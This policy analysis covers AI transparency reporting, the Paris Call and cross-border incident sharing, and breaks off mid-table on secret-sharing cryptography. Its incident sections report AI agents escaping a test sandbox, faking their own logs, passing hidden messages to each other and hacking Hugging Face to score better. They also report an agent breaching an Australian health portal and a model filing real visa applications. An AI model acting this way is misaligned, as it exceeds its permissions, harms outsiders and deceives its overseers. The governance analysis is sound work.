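Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed 20 organisations' reports for the OECD in September 2025. The OECD had published early findings in *Shaping trustworthy AI*. Large companies tended to focus on society-wide risks such as large-scale misuse, and small ones on risks in their own sector. Firms with consumer products often published documentation about their models, while firms that sold to other businesses often gave it to clients privately. Disclosure of training data was inconsistent. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. He also noted that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, so the law may shape some of the content of even voluntary reports.

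The study by Bogen and colleagues, published in January 2026, is more useful for judging the framework because it also drew on people outside the reporting companies. The team came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They read the 24 reports then available, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed civil society representatives, practitioners at major companies and people who had helped design the framework. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample does not represent the AI community as a whole. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one co-author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings.

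The best-supported benefits of reporting are inside the companies. Participants told the OECD that reporting helped them coordinate between departments, clarify who was responsible for what and compare themselves with others. Bogen and colleagues add that the process can expose gaps and bring scattered policies together. A report may also improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, and business customers can use it to ask their supplier better questions. These benefits seem plausible, though much of the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part.

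**Comparability.** Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, which use AI systems in their own work or services. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third relied heavily on links, and a similar share referred readers back to earlier answers. Companies often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some of the largest developers relied most on material they had already published, although they had the most staff to write a detailed report.

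Companies are also divided about fixing this. Bogen and colleagues report that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations and heard objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports. A comparison helps companies with strong safeguards and hurts those with weak ones, which can leave if the system is voluntary.

Bogen and colleagues found that the framework did not make clear which readers its reports were for or how publishing them would lead to safer AI. A corporate customer wants to know whether a product suits its needs, a regulator wants evidence of danger, and another developer wants to borrow good practices. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop it, fewer than half had filed a report.

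Their proposed remedies include a minimum level of detail for each question, more numbers, and a short summary for general readers with technical annexes for experts. They would also have companies mark which parts of a report an outsider had audited, and when. This last change would take the OECD little work, because it could show readers what had been checked without doing the checks itself.

### Version 2.0 and the count of reports

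The OECD launched a second version of the framework on 28 May 2026 and demonstrated it on 2 June (OECD, 2026). The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each group can focus on the questions relevant to its work. The form is simpler and more structured, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and links to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. These changes answer some of the complaints about the first round, but the OECD still does not check what companies write. The changes also fit the OECD's aim of attracting smaller companies, though attracting them may do little for anyone trying to understand frontier AI.

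Published counts of the first-round reports differ mainly because people counted on different dates. The publication dates on the OECD's register explain the gaps:

| Reports | Reached on | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 April 2025 | The first batch that the OECD announced |
| 20 | 28 May 2025 | The reports in the OECD's September 2025 analysis |
| 24 | 18 November 2025 | The reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed |
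| 25 | 29 December 2025 | All reports under the first version |

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* adds to the confusion by saying that the 2025 analysis covered all 25 reports, although five of them went online after the analysis appeared.

The OECD asked companies that wanted to be in its next review to submit reports under version 2.0 by 1 September 2026. The register shows when a report went online, not when it arrived, so it is unclear how many met the deadline. On 2 October the OECD published 31 reports at once, 16 labelled as second quarter and 15 as third quarter. If the label marks the quarter of submission, between 16 and 31 had arrived by the deadline. Four more appeared in November, bringing the total to 35. That is respectable growth for a voluntary scheme, but by the time of the launch more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, and fewer than half of those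 have done so.

Much of the growth has little to do with frontier AI. Ten of the 35 reports come from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, and one of those is from RATP, the Paris public transport operator. A Korean preparatory school has filed under both versions. Among frontier developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and apparently Google have filed under version 2.0, as has Cohere, a Canadian developer. Amazon filed in October 2025 and pledged to do so again, but had no new report on the register by 30 November 2026. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, also pledged to file but has never done so. Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers have no reports on the register.

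Companies have been less strict about yearly updates than the rules suggest. Of the 19 organisations in the first batch, 14 have filed again. The other five, among them AI21 Labs and SoftBank, still had only their 2025 reports on the register at the end of November 2026. The companies that did file again were late. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first reports went online in April 2025 and their next ones in October 2026, almost 18 months later. In the summer of 2026, when AI agents were breaking into outside computers during tests, OpenAI's report on the register still described how it tested GPT-4o. Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to events such as a big jump in capability or a major incident, which would suit frontier AI better than a fixed cycle.

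### The Paris Call and its planned repository

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 would create another public collection. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron had gathered about 50 participants, many by video, to follow up on talks at the G7 summit in June.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society organisations. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but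 omits Sakana AI. Leaders of all three states attended the meeting, so the Dutch list may have mixed attendees with signatories. Six is therefore the safer count of states at the launch, though others can still join.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but his government did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google and Meta did not sign either. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that the participants included no official representative of the European Union, whose AI Office receives some of the most detailed reports that developers write. The signatories also differ from the companies that file with the OECD. Google appears to file there, but Mistral AI, which signed the Paris Call, has not.

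The repository is the most concrete part of the declaration. The signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared public collection. It could hold risk assessments, stress test results, benchmarking tools, and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. If the signatories carry this out, readers could compare results from different models, which they can't do with the OECD's register.

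The other commitments range from firm to very tentative:

- Policymakers, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They recognise a role for an existing international network of government testing bodies in making results comparable.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
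- Developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. They also recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
- All sides will work on sharing information about serious incidents and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

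The mention of internal use goes further than the first OECD questionnaire. But a company can promise to be able to shut down a model it uses internally without promising to tell anyone that the model exists.

Most of the design remains open. The signatories do not say who will host the repository or when it will open. The text lists only what the repository "could encompass", without specifying which models it covers or which findings it must contain. It also does not define "non-sensitive" or say who decides what qualifies. A developer whose safeguards failed a test might reasonably argue that publishing the result would help attackers, and readers would have no way to tell whether the developer was only trying to avoid embarrassment. The repository could address this by recording that a test took place and that its result is being withheld, so that readers would at least know how many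 results were missing.

The official copies differ on verification. The versions published by the Élysée and the Dutch government list it among the areas that need immediate results, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian copy has the same sentence without the word "verification", a difference that may be left over from an earlier draft. All the copies call for independent evaluation elsewhere in the text, but none describes how anyone would check that a published finding is true.

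### Whether voluntary reports are a good start

Critics of the Paris Call focused on enforcement. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it lacked enforcement power, and noted that the text sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents but argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such statements fail unless regulators follow up, "because it hasn't worked before". The OECD's record partly supports him. Companies have missed yearly updates and failed to report as pledged without any visible penalty, and some major developers have never joined.

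The main reasons to start with voluntary reports are practical. The OECD needed no treaty or new law to publish its first reports, and did so little more than a year after the G7 ministers promised to monitor the code. The first round showed that developers and deployers needed different questions, and the second version of the questionnaire provides for that. The original form would have been harder to change if a legislature had fixed it in law. Voluntary reports also reach companies in countries with no disclosure law for frontier AI, and they create a public record. If a company has confirmed in writing that it tests every model before release, it will find it harder to explain later why it skipped one.

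Governments can also make reporting worthwhile without making it compulsory. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and other large customers could count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts, funding or partnerships. This would probably have the most effect on companies that want public-sector customers and the least on those that give their models away. It would also reward companies with poor safeguards for well-written reports unless someone checked the contents.

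Voluntary reporting seems to be a good way to develop a common format, but a poor way to get information that a company would rather keep private. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have all signed the Paris Call and filed under version 2.0 of the OECD framework, could soon test whether it can produce a common format. If all four published results from the same few tests, run under the same stated conditions, outsiders could compare their models directly and would notice the absence of Google, Meta and xAI much more easily.

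## Sharing reports of serious AI incidents across borders

A company's yearly report to the OECD can arrive a few months late without much harm. But news that an AI agent has broken into a government's computers is most useful in the first hours, while the government can still close the security hole and look for damage. An incident system therefore has to do more than a register does. Somebody must define which events count, notice when one happens, tell an authority, judge how serious it is, warn others who may be exposed, find the cause and pass on the lessons.

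Scientists and company leaders broadly agree that there should be a system for sharing incident reports across borders. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism at the UN Security Council in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for rapid and accurate ways to report and classify incidents. The Paris Call's signatories later promised only to work on sharing such information. Three incidents from 2026 illustrate what a working system would have to handle.

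### Three incidents from 2026

**Hugging Face.** In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 700 of them then attacked the servers of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, apparently to do better on the test. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

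OpenAI told the European Commission about its incident before it told the public. Anthropic did the same later that month, after its models had broken into three companies during tests, according to Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information from both companies. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Office later judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California officials said their state, where OpenAI has its headquarters, had no right to a report.

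**The Australian Medicare portal.** An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it got into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the timeline from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

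| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff see the email in a daily check |
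| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber agency) and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

Published accounts disagree on some of these dates. Most put the break-in on 18 June, which is correct in California, where it was late morning, but it was already 19 June in Australia. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, almost certainly by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from access to notice, which is correct only if the count starts on 18 June. According to an early press account repeated in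 Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. But the tabled documents show that the Signals Directorate contacted the company on 16 September and that Services Australia held several discussions with it on 19 September.

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Altogether the agent reached four government systems.

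*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy did not load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's live site. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

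Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions at the same time. One model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained about the delay. A company that reports an incident soon after discovering it can still be months late for the victim.

### Which events count

Legislators have mostly defined a reportable incident by the harm it does. California's SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

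- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, with death or injury as the result;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

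The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the deception clause could have applied. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The state's reading is defensible, but others are possible. The agents had faked logs, and OpenAI was testing their hacking rather than their honesty, so the exception for tests may not have applied. An official who wanted the report would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

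The answer is less certain in the EU. The AI Act counts an event as a serious incident if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the attack, but warn that future incidents may fall outside the duty. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt over whether the Act even covers models that escape from a test. The AI Office's investigation may settle some of these questions.

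In October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA took a different approach, publishing voluntary guidance focused on loss of control. As Hoefer explains, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had set. It counts even if no outsider is harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event falls into a different category.

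The choice of definition decides almost everything in the three cases:

| Definition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The New York and Illinois laws that take effect at the start of 2027 won't change much. Fischer and Presta found that both use essentially the same definition as California's, and that no breakout so far had clearly met it.

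In September the think tank GovAI proposed seven reforms in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The first two are to make near misses reportable and to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The second matters for frontier AI because all three of the 2026 cases happened during testing or internal work. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems*, a 2025 paper, sets out a legally mandated regime for incidents after deployment, which would probably have missed all three.

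A very broad definition would also cause problems. Agents constantly do small things that nobody asked for, and a secretariat that received every example would struggle to spot the important ones. The federal guidance uses the word "significant", which leaves the developer to judge which incidents are important. A platform could avoid much of the argument over significance by adding a factual trigger for reporting, namely that a model acted on somebody else's computer system without authorisation. All three cases meet this test, and an engineer could apply it on the day of the incident without estimating the harm. Near misses inside the company could go into a periodic summary instead.

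Countries also need to record the same facts in the reports they collect. The OECD has published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, as well as definitions that distinguish an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which plausibly could. The European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance that it would align the AI Act's incident monitoring with the OECD framework wherever possible. But the guidance covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and not the separate reporting duty on general-purpose models. The common format is therefore least developed for the models a frontier platform would cover.

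### Noticing that something has happened

OpenAI took about 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, and found it only because it reviewed earlier work after the Hugging Face attack. According to ACS, the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No reporting deadline could have shortened the 54 days, because OpenAI could not report a break-in it had not yet noticed.

Some victims did no better. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australian agencies missed the intrusion completely and that Albanese asked investigators to find out why. Hugging Face noticed its attacker but could not have known straight away whose agents were responsible. GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would let a victim call the right company. Agents might, for instance, carry an identifier in the traffic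 they send. An agent trying to avoid notice might remove the identifier, so this would help most in cases like the visa forms, where the model was not hiding.

Evidence of an incident can also disappear. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the signs of a coming incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company learns of it. GovAI would specify what data developers must keep, and the US guidance recommends logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The Hugging Face agents' false log entries show why the second measure matters and why an agent should not be able to write to the only record of what it did. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, went further at the Security Council and suggested that companies should have to share full records of their agents' actions.

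Employees can also report incidents. The AI Office has opened an inbox where engineers and contractors can anonymously report a developer of general-purpose models and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The separate complaints form for the public requires identification and excludes the rules on general-purpose models. A Philadelphia police officer who received a strange tip would therefore have no obvious place to send it, even under the European system. An international platform could easily accept reports from victims, which would have been useful in the cases where the developer was the last to notice.

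### The first notice

Once a developer knows of a serious incident, the time it has to report varies widely between laws. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will allow 72 hours. The AI Act requires reporting "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed limits. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists these as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for other harms. Developers then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

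The Code binds only companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter, which contains the deadlines. Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Suppose that each set of rules had applied to the Medicare case, and that the clock started on 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI can have discovered it:

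| Rule | Notice due by | Who would have received it | Would the rule really have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | New York's Department of Financial Services | No: not yet in force, and the definition is too narrow |
| EU Code, five days | 17 August | The EU's AI Office | Only if this was a "serious" breach, which is doubtful |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | No: nobody died or suffered injury |
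| What happened | 10 September | A public inbox at Services Australia | OpenAI chose the time and the recipient |

Every deadline in the table would have required a report at least two weeks before the actual notice. But none of the recipients is Australian, and none of the laws clearly obliges them to warn the Australian government, so OpenAI could have met even the strictest deadline without the victim being told.

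OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. It later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The EU's staged reports suit this problem well, because a company can send a few facts early and correct them later. OpenAI's disclosure framework, published on 16 September, is slower for cases that involve outsiders. According to a document in the Australian file, the company will publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need minor investigation. Tom's Hardware found that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Delaying publication can protect a victim who has not yet fixed a flaw, but it does not justify delaying a private call to that victim.

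The recipient also has to be ready. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. A platform needs a contact point in every participating state, staffed day and night, with a way to confirm that a message really comes from the developer.

### Triage and warning

Services Australia treated the email as an ordinary report of a software flaw. Its staff spent days checking that the flaw was real, then rated the impact "low". They were right by the usual standards of computer security, since the portal held aggregate statistics and nobody had lost personal data. But ministers soon described the incident as the first known case of an AI agent getting into Australian government systems without authorisation. The AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email, after a minister's adviser asked whether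 anyone had told the institute.

A single severity score is therefore a poor way to sort AI incidents. A secretariat could give each report two ratings, one for the harm done and one for what the event reveals about the model. The Medicare case would rate low for harm but high for what it reveals about the model, and because of that high rating the secretariat would send the report to an AI safety institute the same day.

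With that in place, the case might have gone as follows. OpenAI files a short notice by 15 August, under a 72-hour rule, giving the date, the portal's address, the flaw and what the agent did. A duty officer sees an Australian government address and calls the Signals Directorate. Services Australia needs about five days to confirm the flaw, as it did in the real case, and takes the portal offline around 20 August, 26 days earlier than it really did. The officer also asks whether other governments run the same reporting software. Any that do receive a private warning about the flaw, without the instructions for exploiting it.

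Even then, the agent would have been inside the portal two months before anyone closed it. How much the lost time matters depends on the flaw. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly found weakness and now take about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is even roughly right, a 72-hour limit is too long for a serious vulnerability in a hospital or a power grid.

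The closest existing model for a duty to warn other countries comes from nuclear power. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell the world until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect in October. A state that has an accident must "forthwith" notify any country the radiation may affect, directly or through the IAEA. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident and follow up with measurements.

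The convention shows that rivals can agree within months on a narrow duty to warn, at least after a disaster. But the duty depends on a government's willingness to admit an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they had had a release, and none reported one. Scientists later traced the probable source to the southern Urals, and Russia denied responsibility.

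An AI version of nuclear accident reporting would be weaker in two respects. Neighbouring countries can measure radiation that crosses their borders, so a government that hides an accident risks being found out within days, but the victim of an AI agent's intrusion may never find the traces it left. Governments also license nuclear plants and know where they are, while the US government may not know what an agent inside a private company has recently done. A duty on states to report incidents would therefore achieve little unless each state first required its developers to report them.

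### Finding out why

The best public account of the Hugging Face attack comes from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. Their report explained how the agents behaved, but OpenAI limited its scope. Mission Local reported that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it had responded.

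GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) examines reporting systems in other industries and proposes a standing agency to investigate incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. The EU has the legal powers to investigate, but GovAI points out that EU reporting rules do not require an independent investigation.

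Civil aviation has a useful rule for incidents that involve several countries. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would lead the investigation of the Medicare case and an American representative would take part. The analogy fails because crash investigators usually have the wreckage, whereas most of the evidence Australia needed was on OpenAI's servers in the United States. Australia could lead the inquiry only if the US government or the company gave it the logs.

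### Passing on the lessons

According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot request California's incident reports, and even copies sent to the legislature and governor may have trade secrets removed. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it receives. If the reporting threshold doesn't change, the first edition could be very short. GovAI notes that no rule in the EU requires developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

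Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information with each other on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how they use the agreement were unclear. Chinese developers and foreign governments would need a different arrangement.

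Advocates of sharing usually point to aviation, with good reason. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived, but only their own company heard about it. The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report their mistakes and close calls. Staff remove identifying details, issue alerts about urgent hazards and add the reports to a public database.

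People are willing to take part because the space agency NASA runs the system and has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator also encourages reports by waiving its penalties for anyone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system has received about two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed who sent one. GovAI has similarly proposed testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

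NASA's system would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Anonymity works in aviation because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. There are only a few frontier developers, and a report that "an agent filed 20 visa applications" would identify Anthropic as soon as the case became known. Reports to NASA come mostly from individuals protecting their licences, while a developer also has to consider lawsuits. NASA's reports also don't reliably measure how often things go wrong, because reporters choose what to send. An AI platform could still copy NASA's separation from the regulator and its protection for early reporters. It should probably promise confidentiality for a fixed period rather than anonymity, which it could not guarantee.

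### What governments are building

Australia has moved furthest towards a legal duty to report AI incidents since the Medicare case. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory, time-bound reporting of breaches and other harms, a new AI safety regulator and some protection from penalties for companies that report on time. Head Topics reported that national standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how to notify the government, but that the length of the reporting period was still unclear. Some recommendations need further work before they can become law, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*. The review also covers how agencies escalate warnings, because faster escalation would have saved several days in September.

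A duty of this kind would close the gap shown in the deadline table, because the developer would have to tell the affected country directly. Australia can probably enforce it against companies that do business there. But if 30 countries each wrote their own version, a developer whose agents had acted in several of them would spend the first day filing separate reports. One possible solution comes from SB 53, which lets California designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, so that a developer that follows them need not report twice. Governments could similarly accept a single notice to an international platform in place of separate national reports.

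**The United States** is preparing a reporting process. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, Hoefer reports, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches and hacks. The guidance from NIST and the two security agencies adds channels for sharing incidents and near misses with them. However, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that no federal law requires such reports and that the task force is not a regulator. They add that the White House accord with the six companies sets no reporting deadlines.

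At their September summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. It is the only arrangement so far that connects the two governments with jurisdiction over nearly all frontier developers. Lee and Hedlin argue that both governments must first find a way to get the information from their own companies. The US government relies on voluntary reports, and its main AI testing centre has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides that power among several ministries and agencies. Many of China's best technical specialists work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a model or its logs.

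The two governments planned their next exchange for November. Lee and Hedlin wanted them to use it to improve the channel, and proposed that China's internet regulator define reporting arrangements while technical bodies develop the tests. Rivalry will limit what either side volunteers. It is easiest to start with incidents that have already reached the other country, since that country may find out anyway and a warning from where the incident began makes it less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

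**Singapore's pilot** is the proposal closest to such a platform. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed it on 28 October at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that he wanted interested countries to agree on incident categories and what to record, then explore secure ways to exchange reports. They would identify practical difficulties before considering anything larger. Wong himself compared the proposal with aviation.

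His pilot would collect reports from governments, businesses and others who use AI, because most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. It would include near misses and events that no law requires anyone to report. That would help with failures in ordinary use, such as a hospital's AI assistant deleting records. It is less clear whether the pilot would have caught the Medicare case, since Services Australia was not using OpenAI's agent and didn't know the agent had visited. Adding a category for organisations affected by AI they don't use would let them report such incidents, but only if they noticed them.

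Participation in the pilot would be voluntary, and exchanges would respect security and commercial secrets. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) noted that Norway and Finland promised expert-level talks but gave no timetable, and that their joint statement did not say anyone had accepted the pilot. The experts could start with past incidents. If each country wrote up the Hugging Face, Medicare and visa cases on the OECD's common form, the countries would soon find out whether they record the same facts and agree on which cases are serious.

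## Sharing confidential reports and checking that they are true

Countries that exchange incident reports will sometimes have to describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. The OECD's register could not hold such a report, because everything on it is public. The body running a platform that accepts confidential reports has to decide who may read each one and check whether it is true. Checking is harder when only a few people can read the report.

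### Who may read what

Confidential systems usually sort readers into tiers. Four would probably be enough for frontier AI:

| Reader | What they could receive | An example from 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Conclusions, summaries and redacted reports | Anthropic's August risk report, published with redactions | Readers cannot judge what is missing |
| Governments | Warnings and test results that affect national security | Tests of Anthropic's safeguards by US and British institutes | A government may use what it learns for its own advantage |
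| A small cleared staff | Complete reports, without redactions | METR's reading of the full sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Very few people can notice a mistake |
| Evaluators on the developer's premises | Internal data, tools and conversations with staff | METR's six-person team at Anthropic | The developer controls the building |

Governments can contribute expertise as well as receive information. Anthropic says the US and British institutes' expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis improves its defences.

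"Cleared" means that the staff have passed security vetting and face penalties if they leak. No international body has such staff for frontier AI, so the example in the table is the nearest private equivalent. The research organisation METR read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage work it was given. METR (2026) then judged the redactions against four criteria, including how much Anthropic had cut, so people who could read only the public version at least learned what an outsider thought of the cuts.

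Each tier would receive a different document about the same incident. After the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, the public needed to know the date, the agency affected and the finding that the AI agent had apparently not seen patient records. Other governments needed to know which software had the flaw. Cleared staff could have studied the agent's full log, including the steps it took to get in. Only someone inside OpenAI could have looked at how the company had trained the agent and asked its engineers why nobody noticed for 54 days. Most of this material becomes less sensitive once the agency fixes the flaw, so each item should have a date for staff to review whether more people can see it.

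### Answering one question without handing over the data

A recipient often needs only one fact from a confidential file. For example, a government that wants to know whether a planned training run will exceed 10^26 operations does not need to see the model's design. Structured transparency means arranging the exchange so that the recipient learns only the agreed answer.

In the simplest method, a trusted inspector reads the file at the developer's office, writes down "yes" or "no", and leaves the file there. Everyone else then depends on the inspector's honesty and competence.

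Cryptography can sometimes replace the inspector. Suppose three developers want to publish the total number of near misses they had last quarter without showing each other their own counts, which are 4, 9 and 2. Each developer splits its count into three random numbers that add up to the count. It keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Number for A | Number for B | Number for C | Secret count |
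|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 31 | −12 | −15 | 4 |
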